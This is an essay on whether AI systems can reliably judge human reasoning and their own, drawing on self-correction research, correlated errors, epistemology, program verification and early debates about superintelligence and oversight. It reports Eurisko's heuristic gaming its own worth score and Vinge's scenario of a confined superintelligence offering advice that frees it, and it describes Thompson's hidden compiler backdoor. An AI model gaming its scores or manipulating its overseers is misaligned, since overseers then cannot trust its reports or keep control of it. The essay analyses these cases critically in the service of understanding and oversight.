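# AI as a judge of human reasoning and of its own

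## The two questions and the terms they need

Large language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots, both produce and assess reasoning. People ask them to find the gap in a proof or the weak step in an essay, and developers use them to grade the output of other models. This raises two questions. The first is whether a person can rely on an AI to find errors in human thinking. The second is whether the AI's own reasoning then needs the same checking, and what could do that checking.

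An invented case raises both questions. A small town lowered the speed limit on its main road, and accidents there fell from twelve to eight over the following year. A resident drafts a letter to the council, arguing that the new limit prevented four accidents and should be extended to every street. She gives the draft to an AI system, which replies that the argument is flawed because accident counts vary from year to year and might have fallen anyway. She asks why she should believe that.

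The system could restate its reasoning or point to its good record on other people's letters. She could show the draft to a second AI, or look up the figures for similar roads where the speed limit stayed the same. Some of these answers are much more useful than others.

If an AI has judged other people's letters well, she has some evidence that it can judge human reasoning. She has much less evidence that it can judge its own, because the mistakes left in its work are ones its reasoning has already missed once. A system might also correct its own arithmetic well but misjudge a letter because it misses something the writer took for granted. The two questions still overlap, since the AI's verdict on her letter is itself a piece of reasoning and may be wrong.

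### Errors of fact, inference and value

The letter could be wrong in several ways. Wrong accident counts would be an error of fact, which the police register would show. Going from "accidents fell after the change" to "accidents fell because of the change" is an error of inference. A short calculation supports the AI on this point. If accidents happen at random, at a steady average of ten a year, the count drops by four or more from one year to the next about one time in five. The letter also assumes that fewer accidents are worth slower journeys on every street. A councillor who disagrees might call that an error of value, but records and calculations can't settle that disagreement.

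In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made a related distinction between the definitions, deductions and first principles of a body of thought, and held that each needs its own kind of assessment. He thought deductions cause little lasting dispute among fair-minded people, because logicians since Aristotle have agreed on the rules. When two people disagree about whether a conclusion follows, they usually differ about a principle that one of them has left unstated. For example, one person infers that a thing must have had a cause because it began to exist, and another rejects the inference because he does not accept that everything with a beginning has a cause.

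An AI that reports a bad inference may have found a missing premise that the writer would readily supply. If that premise is a value, there is no answer key to check it against. Researchers can measure how often a system is right about facts and inferences, but for values they can only measure how often it agrees with a panel of people.

### Detection, correction and verification

Error detection means judging that a piece of reasoning, by a person or a machine, contains a mistake. A false alarm is a correct piece of reasoning reported as mistaken. Self-correction means that a system finds and repairs mistakes in its own reasoning. Self-verification means that a system establishes that its own reasoning or design is correct. This is a stronger claim than self-correction, because a system that has repaired three mistakes may still have a fourth. An outside check is a test whose result does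 not depend on the reasoning under test.

Researchers use "self-correction" more loosely. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the term covers everything from a model revising its answer unaided to one revising with the help of search engines or by running its own code. The paper describes a common procedure in three stages: the model gives an initial response, something generates feedback on it, and the model uses the feedback to refine the response. Errors are detected in the feedback stage, so experiments differ mainly in where the feedback comes from. Some experimenters drew it from the known correct answers, which Kamoi and colleagues call unrealistic because a user who already had the correct answer wouldn't need the model's.

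*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without any external or human feedback. As *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out, a gain made with external feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. If the resident types "are you sure?" and the system changes its verdict, that is at least an attempt at intrinsic self-correction. If she pastes in the figures from other roads, the system is using external feedback.

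### What an accusation is worth

How far she should trust an accusation depends partly on how common flaws are among the arguments the checker receives, which she cannot tell from the accusation itself. Measured rates for real systems differ from task to task, but suppose, for illustration, that 5% of arguments are flawed, and that the checker flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, it would flag 45 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of those 140 accusations, 45 would be right, or about 32%.

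In general, if *p* is the share of arguments with a flaw, *d* the share of flaws the checker catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the same checker throughout, the result swings widely with *p*:

| Share of arguments with a flaw | Accusations that are right | Clean verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
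| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

A checker that does well on a test set where half the arguments contain planted errors can therefore do much worse on careful work, where errors are rare. Catching more flaws barely helps. At a 5% flaw rate and a 10% false alarm rate, only about 34% of a checker's accusations would be right even if it caught every flaw. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to about 83%.

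These numbers make the resident's position look somewhat worse than it is, because the system named the step in her letter that fails and gave a reason, and she can examine that step herself. The arithmetic applies fully when the system gives only a verdict, or a reason she isn't equipped to judge.

### When the checker shares the mistake

If she shows the letter to a second AI instead and it agrees with the first, what she learns from their agreement depends on whether the two systems tend to fail on the same problems.

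Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a solver gets 10% of problems wrong and a checker misses 20% of errors, regardless of which errors the solver is prone to make. Wrong answers then get past both on 2% of problems. Now suppose the checker shares 70% of the solver's errors and always misses those, while still missing 20% of the rest. The shared errors account for 7% of all problems, and a fifth of the remaining 3% adds 0.6%, so wrong answers get through on 7.6%. This checker catches about a quarter of the solver's errors, while an independent one would catch four-fifths.

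Adding more checkers with the same blind spot hardly changes this figure. A second one lowers it to about 7.1%, and no number of them can lower it below 7%. Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem either, because the checker misses 76% of this solver's errors but might well miss only 20% of errors from another source. Correlated errors are mistakes that the reasoner and checker tend to share, so that the checker misses them.

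People, like AI models, make correlated errors, and software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voting routine takes the majority output as correct. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the experiment used 27 versions prepared independently at two universities. Each version was very reliable by itself, but two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Jack Ganssle, who edits the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*, quotes the experimenters'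 conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", though they drew it only for the one problem they had set.

Language models show it as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option, so shared correct answers did not count as similarity. The overlap was higher among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also among more accurate models. The most capable candidates for a checker may therefore also be the least independent. However, the paper acknowledges that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and may attract better models for that reason.

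Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. In their main set of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together carried roughly as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), gives the same answer for *n* = 10 and *r* = 0.21. It also implies that the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/*r*, so at that correlation even a thousand judges would carry less information than five independent ones.

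Changing the type of checker may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of grader, called decision models, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The paper tested only two decision models and could not isolate the cause. One possible cause is shared assumptions from training. Another is disagreement among the human raters whose labels defined what counted as an error, in which case some of the shared "errors" may not have been errors.

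### A reasoner's word about itself

The remaining reply is for the system to vouch for its own reasoning. Reid said that using reasoning to prove that reason is trustworthy is like asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. Reid was criticizing Descartes, who had wondered whether some malignant being gave him deceptive faculties and then tried to remove the doubt by proving that God exists and does not deceive. But if his faculties were deceptive, that proof could be wrong too.

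The American philosopher William Alston gave the name "epistemic circularity" to the fault of using a source of belief to establish that source's own reliability. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, uses sight as his example. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I confirm it by looking. If we repeat this often enough, we might have a record in which 97% of visual beliefs prove true. Arguing from this record that the senses are reliable isn't logically circular, because the premises don't include that claim. But every entry in the record came from somebody's senses. Using a camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises from that source, and he thinks it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all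 basic.

He argues that if a person can be justified in believing what she sees without first having shown that sight is reliable, then the record of successes can justify her in believing that sight is reliable. But such an argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, since that person will not grant the premises. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes, he conceded that this is "a stone instead of bread", because the same defence is open to crystal-ball gazing. The encyclopedia also gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. Each time she looks, she notes the reading, concludes from it how much fuel is in the tank, and records that the two agree. Her record is perfect, but it would also be perfect if the gauge were stuck.

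If an AI audited its old verdicts by rereading the arguments and marking itself right wherever it still agreed, it would be doing much the same thing as Roxanne. It might catch a few careless slips, but it would miss a settled misunderstanding every time. Alston's allowance for circular arguments doesn't help the resident either, because she asked her question out of doubt.

It is easy to take this too far. If nobody may trust a source until an already certified source has approved it, every approval requires an earlier one, and the rule excludes human judgement as well as the machine's. The resident uses her own eyes and arithmetic when she looks up accident figures, and she has no independent certificate for those. No reasoner can argue its way out of such total self-doubt, so it gives her no special reason to distrust an AI. Logicians have established precise limits on what formal systems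 can prove about themselves.

Partial self-checking can catch some of a system's errors. A system asked for the factors of 8,051 may find 83 and 97 by a fallible search, then multiply them to check that the product is 8,051. The same system does both jobs, but an error in the multiplication is unlikely to hide an error in the search. The check covers only the part of the work that it does differently. If the system misread the number at the start, the multiplication will confirm the factors of the wrong number.

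Self-checking is also better at finding faults than at showing there are none. A man's word cannot establish his honesty, but if he contradicts himself under cross-examination, at least one of his statements is false. Likewise, if one AI gives two conflicting answers, it has made a mistake somewhere, though the conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong. Two matching answers prove much less, for the reason the 7.6% figure illustrates. Reid made a similar point. He thought a mathematician was right to grow more confident in a proof when able friends confirm it, and that an opinion common to all mankind can be mistaken only if some cause of error is equally common. Overlap in training text is a plausible cause of shared error among language models.

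If accidents on similar roads also fell by about a third with no change in the speed limit, that gives the resident good reason to rewrite her letter, even if she hasn't decided whether the AI deserves her trust in general.

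## Machine checkers and transhumanist hopes before 2001

By the late 1970s computer programs could diagnose some human mistakes, though on material much easier to judge than a letter about speed limits. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, studied how children get subtraction wrong and wrote a program called BUGGY to model their errors. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), they wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, which is harder than noticing a wrong answer.

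### How BUGGY diagnosed a pupil

Brown and Burton thought that many wrong answers come from pupils who carefully follow a procedure with one faulty rule. They called such a rule a bug, as programmers do. Their program, BUGGY, represented subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as taking one digit from another or borrowing from the next column. To model a pupil, it replaced one correct procedure with a faulty one and worked through the pupil's sums. If it produced the same wrong answers, the faulty procedure was a possible diagnosis.

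A pupil who writes 340 − 126 = 226 instead of 214 could have either of two bugs. The first, a common one, is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. That gives 6 in the units, 2 in the tens and 2 in the hundreds. The second is to copy down the bottom digit whenever the top digit is 0, which also gives 226. Another problem, 352 − 168, can separate the two bugs. A pupil with the first will write 216, while a pupil with the second will write the correct answer, 184, because the top number has no zero.

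The program could mark 226 wrong because arithmetic alone fixes the answer at 214, so false alarms were hardly a danger. Its diagnosis of the pupil's error was less certain, but it predicted every digit of the pupil's next wrong answer, and the next worksheet would show whether the prediction was right. The resident's AI has no such outside check when it tells her that her letter is flawed.

The group ran BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY on the work of thousands of pupils and built a large catalogue of bugs. The programs could only explain errors as combinations of bugs that somebody had already specified. Brown and VanLehn called the catalogue an "ad hoc (by design!)" theory, because they had described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. They then developed what they called a generative theory to predict which bugs learners of a given skill would have.

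The catalogue left a lot out. Orey and John Burton (not BUGGY's Richard Burton) reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that programs of this kind had been unable to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of the undiagnosed children may have made careless slips or changed their method from one sum to the next. So with a perfect answer key, such a program could detect every wrong answer but identify the cause for only about half of the children.

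Pupils can sometimes catch their own bugs. Burton and Brown (1979) called a bug "constructive" if the pupil notices the wrong result and has enough information to work out the cause and correct it. The pupil who wrote 226 for 340 − 126 could add 126 back and get 352 instead of 340. She would then know that something went wrong, but not which rule to change, so she might still be unable to correct herself. Burton and Brown wanted a computer coach to supply the missing information.

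### Infallible machines and proofs that nobody reads

Most reasoning, unlike subtraction, has no routine that always gives the right answer. The mathematician Alan Turing applied this point to machines in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

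Turing had in mind results in logic, some of them his own, showing that no mechanical procedure can correctly decide every mathematical question. A machine that never makes a mistake must therefore leave some questions unanswered. A human mathematician who is stuck tries new methods and sometimes blunders, and Turing thought it fair to allow a machine to do the same. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, he attacked the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and said he expected thinking machines to make mistakes at times. If he was right, a checker that can assess as wide a range of arguments as a person can will sometimes be wrong, and someone will have to find its mistakes.

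In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped to prove mathematically that programs meet their specifications, and eventually to have machines produce the proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that this would fail. They argued that publishing a proof doesn't settle whether a theorem is true, since Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone found the fatal flaw. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem as other people referee its proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it. Errors are corrected, they wrote, "not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians."

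One of their examples shows that this process can stall too. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object, so one of their proofs had to contain an error. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. They had to rely on a new proof from a third group, which supported the Americans, and the Japanese withdrew to think again.

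De Millo and his colleagues thought that nobody would ever give a program verification this kind of attention. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". No one will read the proof, so the programmer must take it on blind faith. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards, making the failure severe when it comes. They noted that the designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified.

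Two of their objections don't depend on anyone reading the proof. The first is that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no formal proof can show that the specification captures it. The second is that checking a program against a specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it to fit the specification or change the specification to account for the failure. After enough rounds the two may agree because they contain the same misunderstanding, which is another way for correlated errors to arise.

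The paper was too pessimistic about verifiers when it predicted that their message for any real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED". In 2009 a team in Australia published a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of several thousand lines, meets its specification. Readers don't have to go through that proof line by line, because they can rely on a proof checker whose trusted core is short enough for people to examine. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that it had made some excellent observations but had pitted sensible engineering against a view of verification held only by its most naive proponents, of whom there were unfortunately quite a few. The two objections about specifications still apply to seL4, since its proof is only as useful as its specification.

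The philosopher James Fetzer agreed that verification could not deliver what its advocates promised, but for a different reason. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) he argued that a proof is valid or invalid whatever the community thinks of it. His objection was that a proof concerns an abstract program, whereas a running program is a physical process. Logic can establish that an ideal machine following certain rules would print 214. Whether a real computer will print it also depends on its chips and on the software that translates the program, and only experience can provide evidence about those. Several computer scientists protested that no serious verifier had ever claimed to prove anything about hardware.

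### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had already shown how far a compiler could mislead someone inspecting a program. A compiler turns the source code that people write into the machine code that a computer runs. It is itself a program, and programmers normally use the old version to compile the new one. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson described how someone could exploit this.

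1. The attacker adds a few lines to the compiler's source code, so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program it inserts a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will see these lines.
2. The attacker adds more lines, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both sets of changes.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes all the added lines from the source.

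The source code is now clean, so an inspector who reads every line will find nothing. Recompiling from that source doesn't help, because the corrupted compiler does the recompiling and puts the changes back.

Unlike an honest mistake, this fault was planted. But a careful person can still follow the whole checking procedure and learn nothing, because the procedure relies on the compiler she is checking. In 2005 David Wheeler, an American security researcher, described a remedy. An inspector compiles the clean source with an unrelated second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, and a match is reassuring as long as the second compiler does not contain the same hidden change, even if it has many other faults.

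### Eurisko and its scores

Thompson's compiler needed an attacker, but in the early 1980s something similar happened without one in Eurisko, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko was meant to discover new concepts using heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. It could also modify its heuristics and create new ones, which makes it an early attempt at a self-improving program. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which went up when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery, and the program favoured heuristics of high worth.

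Lenat reported in 1983 that one of the first heuristics the program created had quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. At first, he and his colleagues couldn't see why. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko's own records rated this heuristic as excellent, and only people who asked what the rule had actually done could see the error. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent, because the rules could alter any of the program's code, including whatever safeguards he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. He also described a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were bad. By luck, that heuristic was among the first Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

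Eurisko did better when its results were tested outside the program. Lenat used it to design fleets for a science-fiction war game and won the national tournament with them in 1981. In the game, a rule couldn't succeed just by adding its name to a list. But it's hard to tell from the win how well the program worked on its own, because Lenat had selected and steered its results throughout and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

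### Keeping every standard open to criticism

Lenat's remedy was to put part of the system beyond revision. In the 1990s a group of transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits, favoured the opposite policy for human thought. They called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines as a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Max More, a philosopher and president of the Extropy Institute, recommended "pancritical rationalism" in an essay for the group's first conference in 1994.

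He took the idea from the American philosopher W. W. Bartley III, who had started from a version of Reid's problem. A rationalist who can't defend reason without relying on it may admit that he has simply committed himself to it, but then a religious believer may claim the same right. Bartley's answer was to stop trying to justify beliefs. A rational person holds every belief open to criticism, including the standards of criticism and the policy of criticising everything. Surviving criticism doesn't guarantee that a belief is true. Telepolis' *New Enlightenment* has a shorter version, in which intellectual authorities must always be open to challenge.

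On the Extropians' mailing list, Gregor Houston complained that people can only criticise rationality by using rationality, and asked whether that wasn't circular. More (1997) replied to him in *Re: RELIGION: The meaning of Life*. A follower of Bartley can answer that circularity is a fault in a justification, and that he isn't offering one. He can add that a standard may fail its own test, which would be a good reason to drop it.

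*Comments on the FAQ*, a 1999 message to the list, raises a harder objection. It asks where the methods of criticism come from if everything is conjecture and criticism, and what makes one method better than another. If a method works, there must be a reason, and the writer thought that pancritical rationalists couldn't look for it without leaving their own position. This may be unfair to Bartley, who would allow people to criticise methods by their results. But it does identify a gap in the policy, since willingness to revise any belief doesn't help someone find out which of his beliefs are wrong. Eurisko could revise almost everything about itself, and that was how one of its rules came to corrupt the scores.

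The policy also works best when there are many critics of roughly equal ability. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected that condition to fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, after which events would pass beyond human understanding. He doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, he wrote, it could eventually offer helpful advice that would also set it free. Keepers who judged that advice on its merits would be checking reasoning much better than their own. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

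### Yudkowsky's argument for any superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined this discussion as a teenager, was more hopeful. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) he wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, and that any further problems were not for humans to solve. He later rejected this view and explained why in a series of posts from September 2008. He describes his earlier thinking there from memory, and warns that he can't bear to reread his old writing and no longer trusts his reconstruction of it.

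The argument as he had it in 1997, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (on the site Read the Sequences), can be set out like this:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none and all outcomes are equally good.
2. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility makes no difference to what anyone should do.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
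4. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it.
5. Any mind that works out what is right will be moved to do it.
6. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do.

Yudkowsky says that he never stated the fifth premise at the time, because it didn't occur to him that it was an assumption.

The algebra in the second step is sound. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, *V*(*a*) the value of an action *a* if it does, and *c* the value of every action if it doesn't. The expected value of *a* is *pV*(*a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. The last term is the same for every action, so it never affects which action has the highest expected value.

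The first and fifth premises together leave out the possibility that people mean something definite when they call an outcome right, but that other minds needn't care about it. A superintelligence could then understand human morality perfectly without following it. If *q* is the probability of this case and *L* is what people would lose in it, building the machine carries an expected loss of *qL*, and that term doesn't cancel.

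Yudkowsky also answered the objection that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right and the objection had no force. This dilemma has the same gap, because it ignores the possibility that the machine might wipe out humanity even though doing so was wrong.

A simple thought experiment makes the fifth premise look doubtful. If a very capable system ranks possible plans and carries out the best, adding a step that reverses the ranking yields a system that can predict and plan just as well but carries out the worst. At most one of the two systems can be doing what is right. Some moral philosophers would reply that a fully rational mind would recognise the reversal as a mistake and undo it. They may be right, but under Yudkowsky's plan everyone's life would have depended on their being right.

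His view of human judgement made the error harder to find. In 1999, according to *Could Anything Be Right?*, he believed he had no information about what was right and couldn't trust evolution, which had built him. If people know nothing about morality, their horror at a machine's plan is no evidence against it, which removes the last available check on the plan. In the same post he answers this earlier view with an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who believes beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. People must have some correct beliefs about a subject, including morality, before they can be wrong about the rest.

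Yudkowsky says that he was good at refuting other people, and thinks he would have found the gap in his own position if he had attacked it as hard as he attacked theirs. He had also declined to define "intelligence" precisely, because earlier thinkers had gone astray by trying. In another of the posts, he still considers that a good reason not to rush into a definition, but says that leaving the term undefined let sloppy reasoning in. This is one man's memory of his own case, but it fits the distinction between judging other people's reasoning and judging one's own. It also gives a reason for the difference: he demanded less of an argument when he liked its conclusion.

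### His first retreat

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 when, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he noticed that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could quickly answer from his own premises that nobody is obliged to respect preferences in a meaningless world. But such people would then have a reason to oppose his project and support one that protected them, and he had believed that his project gave nobody grounds for conflict. He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work and would presumably rather stay alive whether or not life had meaning.

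Yudkowsky took this for a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory and set out to fix it. To do that, he had to say what morality programmers should give an AI if it couldn't derive one from pure logic. He could no longer leave that question to the superintelligence, and for the first time he tried to work out the details. He thinks working them out did more to change his mind than his reasons for starting.

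The patch became Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, and the subject of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still regarded it in 2001 as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. Having the plan let him doubt his old view without feeling that everything was lost, and he admitted a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%. He has since come to think that this gradual retreat did harm. Each doubt was small enough for him to repair the argument and keep most of the strategy. He gave up the assumption that AI couldn't be dangerous and dropped a 1999 plan for an open-source crash programme, but he still wanted to start coding as soon as there was money and still thought researchers should share everything.

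In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky writes that he gave up his old view some time after he wrote a paper on general intelligence in 2002, though he isn't sure of the order of events. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had asked whether his design for an AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably couldn't build anything more alien. Later, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome without any thought. Comparing it with human intelligence and natural selection, he saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities, which need not be good. An AI would steer towards whatever goal its builders had put in. He concluded that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with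 no programs to run.

For anyone using this history as evidence about self-correction, it matters that much of the correction came from outside the original argument. A supporter's likely wishes and a plot device led him to questions he had not reached in years of defending his position. His change of mind also does not show that his later view is right, since he reached it with the same judgement that had failed him before.

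## Objections from 2003 to 2015: outside judges and mistaken goals

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would treat its own goals as possibly mistaken and correct them with its programmers' help. He also asked whether anyone outside the project could tell if the programmers had built the AI properly, and he didn't think a regulator could.

He compared AI with nanotechnology. The Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety recommendations for that field, advised that a self-copying device should encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for this encryption fairly easily and, with more effort, could check that an AI project had included the main structural features of Yudkowsky's design. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained their moral ideas to the AI.

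He also worried that a law would produce only the appearance of compliance. If a law required programmers to write modular code, meaning programs made of separable parts, those who understood the idea would try to do it anyway, and the rest would write code that merely looked modular. He did not believe that any law could both guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and allow a court to verify objectively that it had been obeyed.

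Yudkowsky thought a review board could do some good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would then impose its ideas on the more competent projects too. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who he thought were the most likely to make an AI safe. But elsewhere in the same document, he predicted that growing computer power would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. If he was right, the leading projects would become less likely over time to know how to make their AI safe, which weakens the case for relying on them.

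### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought this put far too much trust in individuals. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) responded to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hibbard expected corporations and governments to run the most powerful AIs on their own five-billion-dollar computers and to give these AIs the aims of making profits or gaining political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force those organisations to protect everyone else, and that it would need a government agency to monitor AI development, much as regulators restrain the makers of cars and household chemicals.

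Hibbard also complained about the wording of the Institute's guidelines on how an AI should learn its own highest goal. They used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", but he could find no rigorous standard for any of them. The programmers or the AI itself would have to decide what the words meant. An AI that decides for itself what counts as a mistake in its goal may use a standard that contains the same mistake.

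In *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a later message to the same mailing list, Hibbard (2003) argued that nobody can reason intelligently about horses unless the word "horse" is connected with the sight, sound and smell of horses. Values that exist only as sentences have the same problem. A machine needs a great deal of learning before the sentences mean anything to it, and it needs some values to guide that learning. He proposed human happiness as the basic value, because machines could soon learn to recognise it in faces, voices and body language.

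Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied for the Institute within a day. He admitted that the theory was incomplete and that he found this alarming. He wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and the computations it knows how to perform. But he denied that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He was more worried about accidents than about bad intentions, and he could not write guidelines that would protect a researcher who didn't already understand enough to write them.

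The argument that only people with deep understanding can judge a design is awkward for a builder to use, because he has to know that he has that understanding, and feeling sure is poor evidence of it. In 1997 Yudkowsky was sure of a plan that he later thought would have killed everyone. An outsider who understands less can still ask a useful question, as Yudkowsky's reader Emil Gilliam did.

Yudkowsky also claimed there was nothing to fight over, since anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that fairly represented humanity. He found it hard to believe that a person who could master that skill would use it for anything "small and mean". He had given up his old assumption that any mind that understood what was right would do it, but he made a similar one about the people who would build the AI.

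Durant Schoon (2003), defending the Institute on the mailing list, gave a different reason for letting the AI look after its own values. Schoon argued that if the AI understood why its values were right, it could work them out again after someone tampered with them or circumstances changed. It would also eventually be the most capable thinker available, and so the best one to choose its successor's values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from values. However well the AI reasoned, it would have to start from a value it had not derived, and a mistake in that value would reappear every time it repeated the derivation.

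Hibbard addressed whether officials could understand a design by putting the burden of proof on the designers, who would have to satisfy regulators that it was safe. He also pointed out that governments had employed very clever people before, for example on the Manhattan Project. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. An inspector can refuse permission if nobody has shown her that a design is safe, even if she doesn't completely understand it. But she will also refuse some safe designs, perhaps while projects that ignore her carry on. Hibbard thought that such projects would struggle because they would have to hide their computers and staff.

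His plan for AIs too advanced for human inspectors is weaker. He suggested that people could trust safe AIs to design more intelligent ones and to verify the safety of each other's designs, and that an AI might ask an independently designed AI for a review. Independent design would help guard against programming errors. But all of these AIs would have human happiness as their basic value, and if that value were flawed, the reviewers would tend to approve designs with the same flaw.

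Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the key disagreement was about speed. If AI improves gradually, there is time for regulation and peer review, but a sudden burst of self-improvement might leave none. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. Yudkowsky thought the change could happen much faster, so he needed a check that would work before the AI was running freely.

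### The Last Judge

As one possible check, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act on the wishes that agreed with each other. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

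Extrapolating the wishes of all humanity is much harder, and the process might do harm even while running exactly as specified. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes went against the whole scheme. However, this safeguard could fail if the AI extrapolated those wishes incorrectly.

He therefore considered having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He hadn't decided whether this was necessary and left the question to a future theory. But when a reader worried that the majority's extrapolated wishes might override individual rights, he offered the judge, or whatever other verification the theory required, as the safeguard. He wrote that the process could in theory do arbitrarily awful things, but that the Last Judge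 would have to approve them first.

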